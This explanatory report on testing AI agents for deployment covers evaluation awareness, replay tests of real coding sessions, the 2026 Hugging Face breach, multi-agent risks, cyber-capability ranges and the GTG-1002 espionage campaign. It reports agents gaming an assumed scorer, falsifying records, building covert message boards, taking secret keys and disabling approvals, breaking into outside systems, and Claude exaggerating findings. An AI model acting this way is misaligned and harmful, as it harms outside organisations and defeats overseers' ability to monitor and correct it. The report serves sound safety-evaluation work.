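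Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only when it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test is weaker evidence of how it would behave in real use. AISI has not determined whether this was the case. OpenAI notes that in earlier incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before they acted.

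### Evaluation awareness

A model that detects it is being tested may behave better because it expects to be graded, or worse because it thinks no real person can suffer. In November 2025, AISI described software it had built to reduce this effect by making test settings look more like real deployments. In April 2026, it reported that an agent investigating one of its sandboxes had identified the institute by name and inferred who one of its human operators was, despite the initial countermeasures.

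Researchers usually measure evaluation awareness by reading the chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it answers or acts. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, evaluated a near-final version of Astra over three days. At one of the highest reasoning-effort settings, the model mentioned that it was being evaluated in 41.1% of samples, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5. At the maximum setting, Astra did so in 50.6%.

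Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence either way, given so much awareness of being tested and so little time. In one test, a simulated research job, Astra falsified data in only 17 of 10,000 runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 36 of 100. Counted as in the previous section, Astra's result is strong evidence of a low rate. But running a test 10,000 times only makes the estimate more precise, and cannot correct it if the model behaves differently when it isn't being tested.

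The measured rates are also hard to interpret because a model may notice a test without mentioning it in its chain of thought. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote there. A model may also mention a test and then do what it would have done anyway. Comparing its behaviour in recognised and unrecognised tests would help, but researchers can't reliably tell which tests it recognised because they have to rely on the same chain of thought.

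### Building tests from real use

One remedy is to start from real tasks that people have given an agent. OpenAI took 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. For each one, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model redo that turn. Another language model simulated the replies from the agent's tools and could run code in a reconstructed copy of the user's workspace. An automatic monitor then classified any misbehaviour and rated its severity from 0 to 4.

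At severity 3, the agent does something that a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. The monitor raised 34 flags at severity 3 or above for Astra (0.063% of tasks) and 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135%). In one case, a user asked Astra to find out why notifications were arriving twice, and it took a secret key from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. In another, Astra set up an hourly helper agent with far more permissions than the job required and turned off approval of individual actions. These are small versions of what could go wrong with an office agent, and they happened during everyday work rather than in a test designed to provoke them.

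Real tasks also gave Astra fewer reasons to suspect a test. It mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, far less often than in Apollo's scenarios. But the rate was 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions, so the simulation still wasn't entirely like real use. When OpenAI asked a judge model to pick the real trajectory from a pair, the judge chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The comparison hardly changed when OpenAI left out all tasks in which either model voiced suspicion, and Astra still received about 57% fewer severe flags.

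OpenAI warns that the result is better evidence about use inside the company than outside it. Its engineers give an agent different tasks and access than a dentist's receptionist would. The method also needs past sessions that someone can reconstruct, which a company launching its first agent won't have. Even when those sessions exist, they reflect what people asked of the old agent, given what it could do. People may give a better agent a week's work and a payment card, and no past session will resemble that.

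Rerunning only the last turn can miss mistakes that grow over many turns, because they begin in the earlier turns, which OpenAI held fixed. The test also cannot rule out rare failures. Neither model received a severity-4 flag, the level for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. With no such flag in 54,218 tasks, the upper bound on the rate is about 1 in 18,000. At that rate, the office agent could have up to 55 such sessions a day, even if the simulation were perfect and the monitor never missed one.

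OpenAI also builds difficult tests from real conversations that its existing models handled badly. These tests are good for checking whether a new model has improved, but the company stresses that their error rates do not represent average use. The office agent's developer would need both a random sample of sessions to estimate how often the agent fails and a collection of its worst sessions to check that a repair has worked.

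### Whether better tests would have been enough

There is good evidence for the view that the developers involved in the incidents of July 2026 tested too little. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI took some of the hardest problems from a hacking benchmark and placed a tempting but forbidden shortcut in the software around each one. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, mounted a substantial attack on the shortcut in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort. At that rate, five runs would have had a 98% chance of showing the failure at least once, so a small test could have revealed it without large-scale use if someone had thought to run it.

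OpenAI's long-running model supports the same argument. OpenAI's two main examples seem to show that the tests were too short for this model. A developer could have planned an hour-long task with conflicting instructions about where to post the results. OpenAI maintains that no fixed set of evaluations can anticipate every behaviour, which is surely true, but these examples can be explained without that general claim.

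Better tests can catch a known hazard when it returns, but they give much less assurance about a similar one that nobody has documented. GPT-6 Astra did not attempt the forbidden shortcuts in a test that OpenAI had not trained it on. Yet in AISI's simulation, which also involved a hard hacking task and a forbidden way around it, the same model attacked outsiders in 12% of runs when the instructions did not mention the internet. Someone who had seen only the first result might have concluded that OpenAI had fixed the problem.

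The timing of tests also matters. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told The Indian Express that outside evaluators usually check only the finished model, although much of the harm can happen during training and internal testing. He wants them to assess the training process itself. Asked about the AISI case, the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly". AISI did act quickly once the alarm sounded, but the agents had been active since 25 July. The alarm came from AISI's general security monitoring because nothing was monitoring the evaluation itself as it ran.

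## Testing what many agents do together

The tests in the previous sections cover one agent at a time. The AISI incident showed a limit of that approach, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used. Office agents will interact much more. In a million sessions a day, they will email each other, compete for the same delivery slots and read the same websites, so the company also needs to know what they do as a group.

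### Why agents can pass alone and fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' incentives. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together, as when two office agents each assume the other has sent a contract. In conflict, agents with different goals do avoidable damage, for example by reserving every meeting room in a building to keep a rival firm out. In collusion, agents cooperate when they should compete, as when sellers' agents keep prices high. Each agent may do exactly what its own user wants, so it would pass a test run on it alone.

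Hammond and colleagues also list seven risk factors that make such failures more likely. The examples here apply them to office agents.

| Risk factor | Example |
|---|---|
| Information asymmetries | A supplier's agent knows about a shortage and the buyer's agent doesn't |
| Network effects | A wrong delivery date spreads from one agent's email to hundreds of other agents |
| Selection pressures | Customers keep the agents that win them the best slots, so pushy agents become common |
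| Destabilising dynamics | Two agents keep raising their bids in response to each other |
| Commitment and trust | Neither agent can prove that it will keep a promise, so a good deal falls through |
| Emergent agency | A group of agents does something that none of them would or could do alone |
| Multi-agent security | An attacker divides a harmful job so that each agent sees only a harmless part |

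Single-agent tests struggle to reveal these risks because the tester writes the messages the agent receives. In real use, other agents write many of them, and what they write depends on what the agent sent earlier, so testers can't collect those messages in advance. Saved conversations also go out of date when the company updates the agent, because the new version will get different replies.

### Ten failures a day or a thousand at once

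Agents can fail together without communicating. Suppose the office agent leaks ten files a day on average. If the leaks have separate causes, the company will see about ten every day. If they have one cause, such as a faulty update or a malicious web page that many agents read, it might see none for 99 days and 1,000 on the hundredth. A response team that can contain 50 leaks a day would easily keep up with ten a day, but it would need 20 days to contain 1,000, and most of those files would stay accessible to strangers for a week or more.

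The average failure rate is the same in both patterns, but the variance of the daily total is very different. For *n* sessions that each fail with probability *p*, where any two outcomes have correlation *ρ*, that variance is

*np*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*].

If sessions are independent, *ρ* is zero and the variance is about 10, so the daily total usually stays within about six of the average. With one bad day in a hundred, the variance is about 9,900, which implies a *ρ* of roughly 0.001. Nobody would notice such a weak correlation by comparing two sessions, but it greatly increases the variance because it adds up across the 500 billion or so pairs that a million sessions form.

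The company's 3,000 test sessions have about a 3% chance of showing an isolated leak. If it runs them all on one day, its chance of seeing a shared failure is only about 1%, because it would have to pick the bad day. Spreading the tests over 100 days raises that chance to 3%, but only if the shared cause also reaches the test environment. For example, a malicious page on the open web would never reach a test agent that reads saved copies of 50 websites.

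### Petrol prices and the flash crash

Automated systems produced group effects before AI agents existed. In Germany, software that sets petrol prices became widely available in 2017. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between the pump price and the wholesale cost. They had no list of the stations that used the software, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in pricing behaviour. Stations that adopt software may also differ from the rest in other ways, so the researchers used adoption decisions made at the brands' headquarters to isolate the software's effect.

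Margins rose after stations adopted the pricing software, but only at stations that had local competitors. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if every station adopted it. A trial at one station whose rival still set prices by hand would therefore probably have found no effect on margins. The study suggests that the software weakened competition, though higher margins alone don't prove that anyone intended this.

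The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 happened much faster, in 15 minutes. The essay for SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, attributes it partly to escalating interactions between high-frequency trading algorithms and puts its cost at about $1 trillion. Most of that was a fall in market value that soon largely reversed.

The American market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, published a joint account later that year. An investment firm had used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on a share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program set its pace by the volume of trading in the previous minute, regardless of price. High-frequency traders bought some of the contracts and then began selling them to one another, which increased the volume, so the program sold faster. In one 14-second period, these traders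 bought and sold more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The futures price stopped falling after the exchange automatically paused trading for five seconds.

Testing the selling program on recorded prices and volumes from an earlier day would have missed this feedback, because recorded data doesn't change in response to the program's sales. Any test that replays saved messages to an office agent has the same problem.

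### The Hugging Face breach

The best-documented case of AI agents acting as a group occurred in a test before any public release. In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in parallel on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking skills. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation. Researchers from METR, which measures what AI agents can do, and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, later spent six days at OpenAI examining the records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had created a message board inside an internal service not meant for communication. They had sent more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July, and about 700 of the agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face.

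AI agents got into Hugging Face's internal systems and copied private data and code. *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, by Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien, calls this the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved organisation's systems from start to finish on their own.

Agents seem to have started using the board because of impossible tasks. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks in its internal tests had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had not meant to set impossible tasks. Agents that couldn't find a legitimate solution searched their environment for another way to pass. Agents were also more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer.

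Within three hours of the first message on the board, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary of the joint findings, reports that the agents had a general method of cheating within four hours. Their reasoning shows that they did not use it straight away because they expected an automatic scorer to read their trajectories and disqualify them. OpenAI had never set up such a check, but the agents spent days trying to defeat it, and that effort led to the attack on Hugging Face.

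METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI described an attempt to find or steal the solutions. The two aims overlapped. When METR had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, the model tagged 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as interested in solutions or earlier trajectories. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail.

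### What the group added

A single-agent test could have revealed the cheating, and perhaps an attempt to leave the sandbox. In May, during training, one agent had already tried and failed to reach the internet when it couldn't complete a spreadsheet task. It would have been much harder to see in such a test what agents did after reading each other's messages. METR found that, of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% soon joined in. Only about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents ever used the board, so a small random sample of agents might not have shown any of this.

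The agents also divided up the work. One with a large remaining budget took over the first agent's notes and began assigning jobs. It sent roughly 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active, and nine of 30 randomly sampled trajectories contained work that could be traced back to it. Other agents recruited those with little time left and urged them to end their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scoring worked. An agent can't normally observe its own scoring because the scorer runs after the agent stops. METR judged that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

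The agents often coordinated poorly, however. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when nobody replied. The group never found a general way past the scorer during the period METR studied, and METR can't tell how much of the cooperation helped and how much was a distraction. The attack also slowed partly by accident. Early on 12 July, many agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, and METR doesn't know why.

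About 95% of the agents behind these results used a research prototype that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never intended to release. The rest used GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly sold model, with its cyber safeguards off. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that its normal product instructions and software could cut a model's tendency to break into forbidden systems by a factor of more than 100. That is promising for ordinary customers, but the agents in the breach encouraged one another, and a low rate for one agent doesn't show how a thousand would behave once one of them had broken in.

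### Who noticed, and when

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face. Around 26 May, one of its teams saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access it wasn't allowed to have. OpenAI's report gives the later dates.

| Date in 2026 | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | OpenAI staff traced a security alert to ExploitGym and found agents using a message board | Advised that the test need not stop |
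| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service | Took the service offline, added fixes and resumed tests on 7 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face, which had shut the agents out on 13 July, disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked the next day whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | OpenAI received an alert about agents attacking its own systems | Began an investigation and stopped the tests soon afterwards |
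| 20 July | OpenAI staff found evidence linking its agents to Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face, then made a public disclosure on 21 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings, and the dates strongly support this. The staff who responded on 27 June knew about the message board, but in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand its significance. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses it had found in the internal service the agents had used and restarted the tests. It had not addressed the agents' tendency to look for one another, and new agents built another board within two days.

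METR's outside investigation also has gaps. METR believes it had a bit over 90% of the relevant activity on the board. The trajectories were so long that its researchers relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, to analyse them. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face* (Kahn, 2026) notes that OpenAI limited the investigation's scope and time and gave the investigators no access to the prototype, and argues for a regulator with the power to compel evidence. METR's account is still the best available on how the agents behaved, but it was not designed to judge OpenAI's safeguards.

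### A security failure or something new

In September 2026, the UN's scientific panel published a brief on the breach. Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026) quotes the panel's view that the immediate lesson is about neglected cybersecurity basics and safeguards that lag behind capabilities. The panel is more seriously concerned that today's training methods can produce agents that pursue their own goals, deliberately ignore safety instructions and hide what they do. It also warns that a local failure could spread across organisations and borders.

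Analysts at the security company Recorded Future argue in *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure* that the agents' techniques were largely familiar from human attacks, and that the greater problem was OpenAI's failure to monitor its agents and prepare to stop them. They point out that most of the roughly 17,600 actions Hugging Face recovered belonged to failed attempts. In their view, the incident doesn't show that the models had human-like intent or a malicious objective of their own.

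The evidence favours Recorded Future's view that OpenAI could have prevented this breach. OpenAI's staff could have stopped the test on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, without any new theory of how agents behave. OpenAI also estimates that the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It made that estimate with hindsight, but the table makes it plausible.

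The panel's more serious concern includes three claims, with varying evidence. There is good evidence that agents knowingly broke their instructions. METR found many agents that wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task and joined anyway, while one refused to take part. There is also evidence of concealment, but it is more limited. At least 96 of about 1,300 trajectories contained records that agents had falsified, but the cases METR found were small experiments, and Greenblatt reports that agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They were mostly trying to fool the automatic scorer.

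The claim that the agents had goals of their own is the least certain. Some agents gave up their chance of passing to help others, which looks like a departure from the goal OpenAI had given them, but many of them expected to fail anyway and so had little to lose. Their training could also explain the behaviour. OpenAI had trained its models to work with other agents through an official tool, and it believes this habit carried over to improvised channels. In one training run that contributed to the prototype, the more serious forms of unauthorised communication increased sharply as training went on.

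Better security would probably have prevented the harm to Hugging Face, but it wouldn't have removed the behaviour. This matters a lot for a company whose agents must talk to customers and suppliers, because the company can't cut off their communication.

### Designing a population test

A population test runs many agents together and measures what the group does. Most importantly, testers need to run the same agents on the same tasks twice, once in real isolation and once with shared resources, so that they can attribute any difference to contact between the agents. The breach did not provide this comparison, and METR couldn't try it with the prototype because OpenAI had locked the prototype away after the incident.

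For the office agent, the company might simulate 20 firms with one agent each, then ten, then 50, since some effects appear only above a certain number of agents. The petrol study suggests also varying the share of firms that use the agent. Results from a test in which one firm in 20 has the agent may not hold in a market where all of them do.

The agents would need the resources they will share once deployed, such as calendars, file stores and booking sites. The test should cover anything that one agent can change and another can read, whatever its official purpose. OpenAI's internal service was meant to supply software, and nobody had planned for it to be a place to leave notes. Some tasks should be impossible. The test should also last for days, because in July about two and a half days passed between the first message on the main board and the start of the attack.

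A company can't build a realistic population from its own agents alone. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* distinguishes deployments where one organisation governs every agent, where several organisations agree on common rules, and where agents meet on public infrastructure with nobody in charge. A company can test the whole system itself only when it governs all the agents. Otherwise it needs other developers to cooperate, and the 2025 SIPRI essay found no framework that required or enabled laboratories to test their agents against one another. The essay proposed secure, neutral sandboxes for models from different providers.

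The company must also measure the agents as a group, because an average failure rate per agent would hide problems that appear only at that level. It could record the largest number of failures in any one hour, how far an error spreads, and whether the agents together obtain something that none could obtain alone. For sellers' agents, it could compare prices with those in the isolated runs.

Counting agents instead of populations would greatly overstate the evidence. A thousand agents that share a calendar and read each other's messages count as one test of the group, however many sessions they complete. If the company ran 20 separate populations and saw no collective failure, the zero-failure calculation would give an upper bound of about 14% on the rate at which such populations fail. Analysing the results can also be expensive. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing credits in six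 days to analyse a single incident.

Smaller experiments can still show effects that single-agent tests miss. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) put between 24 and 200 copies of a language model into a naming game. In each round, two agents chose a name from a list without seeing each other's choice. They earned points if the names matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, and nobody told it that it belonged to a larger group.

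The populations settled on a shared name without central direction. They could strongly favour one name even when individual agents, tested before they had any history, showed no preference. Testing a single agent without a history would have missed this bias because it developed through the interactions.

Choosing a name is far simpler than running an office, and the researchers used models that are now old. But the experiment allows a direct comparison between individuals and populations, which isn't possible from the record of the Hugging Face breach. In a further trial, the researchers added a small group of agents that always chose a different name. A large enough minority could switch the whole population to that name, though the size needed varied between models. A useful version of this trial for the office agent would place a few hostile agents among the 20 firms and add more until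 the others began to follow them.

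## Tracking capabilities and misuse that grow after release

A test before release, whether of one agent or a whole population, shows how the agents behave at the time of the test. Afterwards, the company may give the same model more computing time, better software to work in or new tools, and customers may stop checking what it does. Even though the model's parameters stay the same, the agent can then do things that it couldn't do, or had no chance to do, during testing.

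### More computing for the same model

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words, so a token limit restricts how long a model can work on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI 5 million to 30 million tokens per attempt at hard tasks in software, mathematics, medicine and academic knowledge. The usual limits are ten to a thousand times lower. The paper also uses earlier results from two sets of hacking tasks.

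The researchers made two simple changes to the scaffold, the software that gives a model tools, memory and a loop in which to act. First, when a session grew too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaced the early part with a summary. Second, the model could submit up to 999 answers in one attempt. In half the attempts it learned whether each answer was right, and in the other half it received only an acknowledgement. An office agent usually gets an amount of feedback somewhere between the two. For example, a booking site confirms an order, but the agent may not find out that it emailed the wrong person.

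Resubmission improved scores on all five sets of tasks, but the benefit of extra tokens varied a lot. AISI reports that raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. Newer models usually scored higher at large budgets, so a test with a small budget can hide much of the difference between an old model and its replacement. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports a larger effect for a single model, GPT-5.3-Codex, which succeeded half the time at hacking tasks that take a human expert 3.1 hours. When researchers reran its failed tasks with 10 million tokens, the task length at which it succeeded half the time rose to 10.5 hours.

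*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), finds that extra computing brings diminishing returns and then a plateau for the models of every period it examined. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* finds no plateau in simulated network attacks, where each tenfold increase in tokens brought roughly the same gain. Both results show diminishing returns, since equal gains for each tenfold increase mean that the tenth million tokens adds far less than the first. MIRI also finds that the largest useful budget has grown over time, so a plateau measured on last year's model is a poor guide to this year's.

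### 177,000 tools for agents

An agent that can only read a bank statement can misread it, but it can't withdraw money. In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) tracked the tools that developers published for agents between November 2024 and February 2026. The tools all used the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to other software, and came in packages called MCP servers.

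Stein, who works at AISI and the University of Oxford, searched GitHub and a registry called Smithery and found 73,338 possible servers. A language model removed documentation, unrelated code and other false matches, which left 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools, up from about 4,900 tools in January 2025. The model also sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by sending an email or editing a file. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning each classified 100 tools and agreed with the model 81% of the time.

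Over the 16 months, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. They made up only 36% of published tools, so the rise reflects what people chose to install. General-purpose tools, which let an agent control a browser or run any code, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. They matter most for testing because a tester can't list everything an agent might reach through a browser. The number of servers that could make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

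Downloads are a rough measure of use. Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers, and a download records an installation rather than an action. The calculation counts each installation as one use of every tool in the package, so a package with 20 action tools counts 20 times as much per download as a package with one. The data leave out tools that firms build privately and the ready-made connectors inside chatbots. Software and IT packages accounted for 90% of downloads, which may largely reflect what programmers were trying out. The study is good evidence that developers increasingly equip agents to act, but it can't show how often agents act or what happens when they do.

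### Users who stop checking

Anthropic can see more of what happens after installation. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers millions of interactions with its models after release, including sessions of its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent act without approving its individual steps in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions behind them, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.)

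The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns, at the 99.9th percentile, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before falling back somewhat. The growth was smooth across Anthropic's model releases. Anthropic infers that users' growing trust and ambition contributed to it, and that its models could already handle more independence than users gave them.

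Anthropic's later evidence makes it harder to accept its view that the rise in interruptions suggests experienced users still supervise the agent, only in a different way. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence, since most requests are probably safe. But Anthropic also paid 1,053 professional testers to work in a trial environment and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers blocked 13.6% of these commands overall, with a rate of about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests.

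Anthropic published these figures to promote an automatic check that blocked 89% of the same commands. The check became the default for most individual and team plans in August 2026. The testers were also working on someone else's project, so they had less to lose than a real user. This may partly explain the low overall rate, but it explains less of the fall during a session.

A company that relies on human approval should therefore test whether people refuse dangerous requests, as well as testing the agent. Suppose the office agent asks before every risky action, and the company's testers refuse 90 of every 100 dangerous requests because they read each one. If customers behave like Anthropic's paid testers, they will refuse only about 14. The number of dangerous actions that go ahead would rise from 10 to about 86 without any change to the model or the product.

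### A network attack in 32 steps

These changes are best documented for hacking. AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a corporate network of about 20 machines. An agent starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring it to taking full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The table gives results with a limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

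| Model | Average steps | Attempts that completed the range |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 3 of 10 |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 of 10 |

AISI tested Mythos Preview before its deployment in April 2026, and *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reported that it was the first model to complete the cyber range The Last Ones. Anthropic then gave the institute a later version of the model, which completed The Last Ones twice as often. This version was also the first to complete a second range, a simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic also supplied this stronger version to its partners. A partner that relied on the first result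 would have underestimated the model it was using.

With only ten attempts per version, the results would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time even if both versions had the same true success rate of 45%. The success on the second range makes it more likely that the improvement is real. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that later versions of one model can meaningfully change its estimate of what leading models can do.

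The range is easier to attack than a well-defended company network. It has no defenders or defensive software, the agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms, and the designers built in a route to the end. The agent also starts inside the network. AISI therefore concludes only that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended systems once someone has given it access. But the range also leaves out help that a real attacker could provide, such as stepping in when the agent gets stuck, and AISI expects that models would get further with more than 100 million tokens. The result may overstate the risk to organizations with security staff on duty around the clock and understate it for those with no security staff.

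### A doubling time that keeps changing

To track progress across models, AISI estimates how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, before a model's success rate falls below 80%. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this length had been doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, and AISI could not yet say whether they marked a new trend or a single jump.

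The revision matters a lot for planning. A length that doubles every *D* months grows by a factor of 2^(12/*D*) in a year, which is 2.8 when *D* is 8 and 5.9 when *D* is 4.7.

The estimates are less certain than the exact figures suggest. AISI timed human experts on just over a third of the tasks and used expert guesses for the rest. Only six tasks take eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all of them every time, so AISI can no longer use them to find the limit of its ability. However, the 4.7-month estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single earlier model was left out, and AISI calculates a similar 4.2 months from METR's separate data on software tasks.

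The measured rate also depends on how many tokens a model can use per attempt. AISI set the limit at 2.5 million so that it could compare models over time, although it knows that this understates what newer models can do. The Decoder reports that the institute found a trend about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens. A government that plans its defences around the lower limit would therefore underestimate attackers who use more tokens.

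### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Attackers were using a released model before any model had completed the range. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed a spying campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a few of them. It had built its own scaffold around the agent and connected it to other software through MCP, so the model was running with a scaffold and tools that Anthropic had not chosen.

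*Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* summarises Anthropic's account, in which the attackers split complex attacks into smaller tasks and automated 80–90% of the operations. People stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September 2025, investigated for ten days, closed the accounts and warned the organisations affected. It could detect the activity and close the accounts because the model ran under its control, as an open-weight model would not.

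Outside security researchers doubted parts of Anthropic's account. The company had published no technical traces, such as network addresses, that other defenders could look for in their own records, and had not named the victims. Some researchers also questioned how much the agent had helped, because the attackers relied largely on common hacking tools and failed to breach most of their targets. Anthropic reported that Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have login details that didn't work.

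The 80–90% figure is especially hard to interpret. An agent that sends thousands of requests will account for most of the operations by almost any count, even if people make every decision that matters. Readers can infer little from the figure about whether the group could have done the same work without the agent, or how many more people it would have needed. The campaign is better evidence that a determined group can get a released model to do most of the routine labour of an attack.

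### Harmless requests that add up

The group got past Claude's training partly by pretending to work for a security company testing its clients' defences. It also gave Claude tasks that looked ordinary on their own. In an office, a user could similarly prepare for a fraud by asking an agent questions that would be reasonable from a new colleague, such as when the finance director is on holiday, how she usually phrases her emails and who approves payments.

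A check that looks at one request at a time has little evidence of misuse. Suppose one customer in 10,000 is planning a fraud, and a fraudster is twice as likely as an honest customer to send a certain kind of request. After one such request, the chance that the customer is a fraudster is about 1 in 5,000, which is too low to justify closing the account. If the requests are independent evidence, ten of them multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the chance rises to about 1 in 11. If the fraudster sends each request from a different account, the chance for each account stays at about 1 in 5,000.

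Even the developer has difficulty linking the requests. Anthropic says it cannot reliably group API requests into sessions, so it has to analyse them one by one. Refusing every request that could be part of an attack would also block professional network security testers, who make very similar requests.

### Patching before the capability spreads

Agents can find software vulnerabilities both for attackers and for the defenders who fix them. Defenders have an advantage while the strongest models are available only from developers who can restrict access, monitor use and close accounts. They lose that advantage once open-weight models have similar abilities, because users can remove those models' safeguards.

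In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put leading open-weight models four to seven months behind the frontier. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June, matched models from four months earlier on short hacking tasks and one from almost seven months earlier on the cyber ranges. AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Open-weight models are also cheap to run. An attempt at a cyber range cost roughly $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the open-weight DeepSeek V4-Pro, though DeepSeek V4-Pro got much less far.

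The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. AISI and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested it before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts and reached step 17 on average (CAISI, 2026). Opus 4.6, released in February, had averaged 16 steps, so comparing averages gives a delay of about five months, within AISI's range. Kimi K3 was still far behind the strongest American models of the day, which averaged 28.5 steps. In a separate test with 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, those models gained the most serious kind of control over the program in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 did so in none.

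Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open-weight models take four to seven months to catch up, they would match it between early August and early November. AISI warns that the past delay does not predict whether they will match this particular jump in capability, and Kimi K3 had not done so in July. Software makers can still use these dates for planning. Before then, they need to confirm each flaw, write and test a fix, and get users to install it. Publishing a fix also shows attackers where the flaw was, so users who update late may be in more danger than before.

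The Firefox browser shows how much defenders can gain. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in it in about two weeks, and Firefox's maker, Mozilla, rated 14 of them high-severity. In April, Mozilla released a version of Firefox that fixed 271 flaws found with an early version of Mythos Preview. Defenders do not always need the strongest model. When AISI tried several leading models on a copy of its own systems, all found weaknesses worth fixing.

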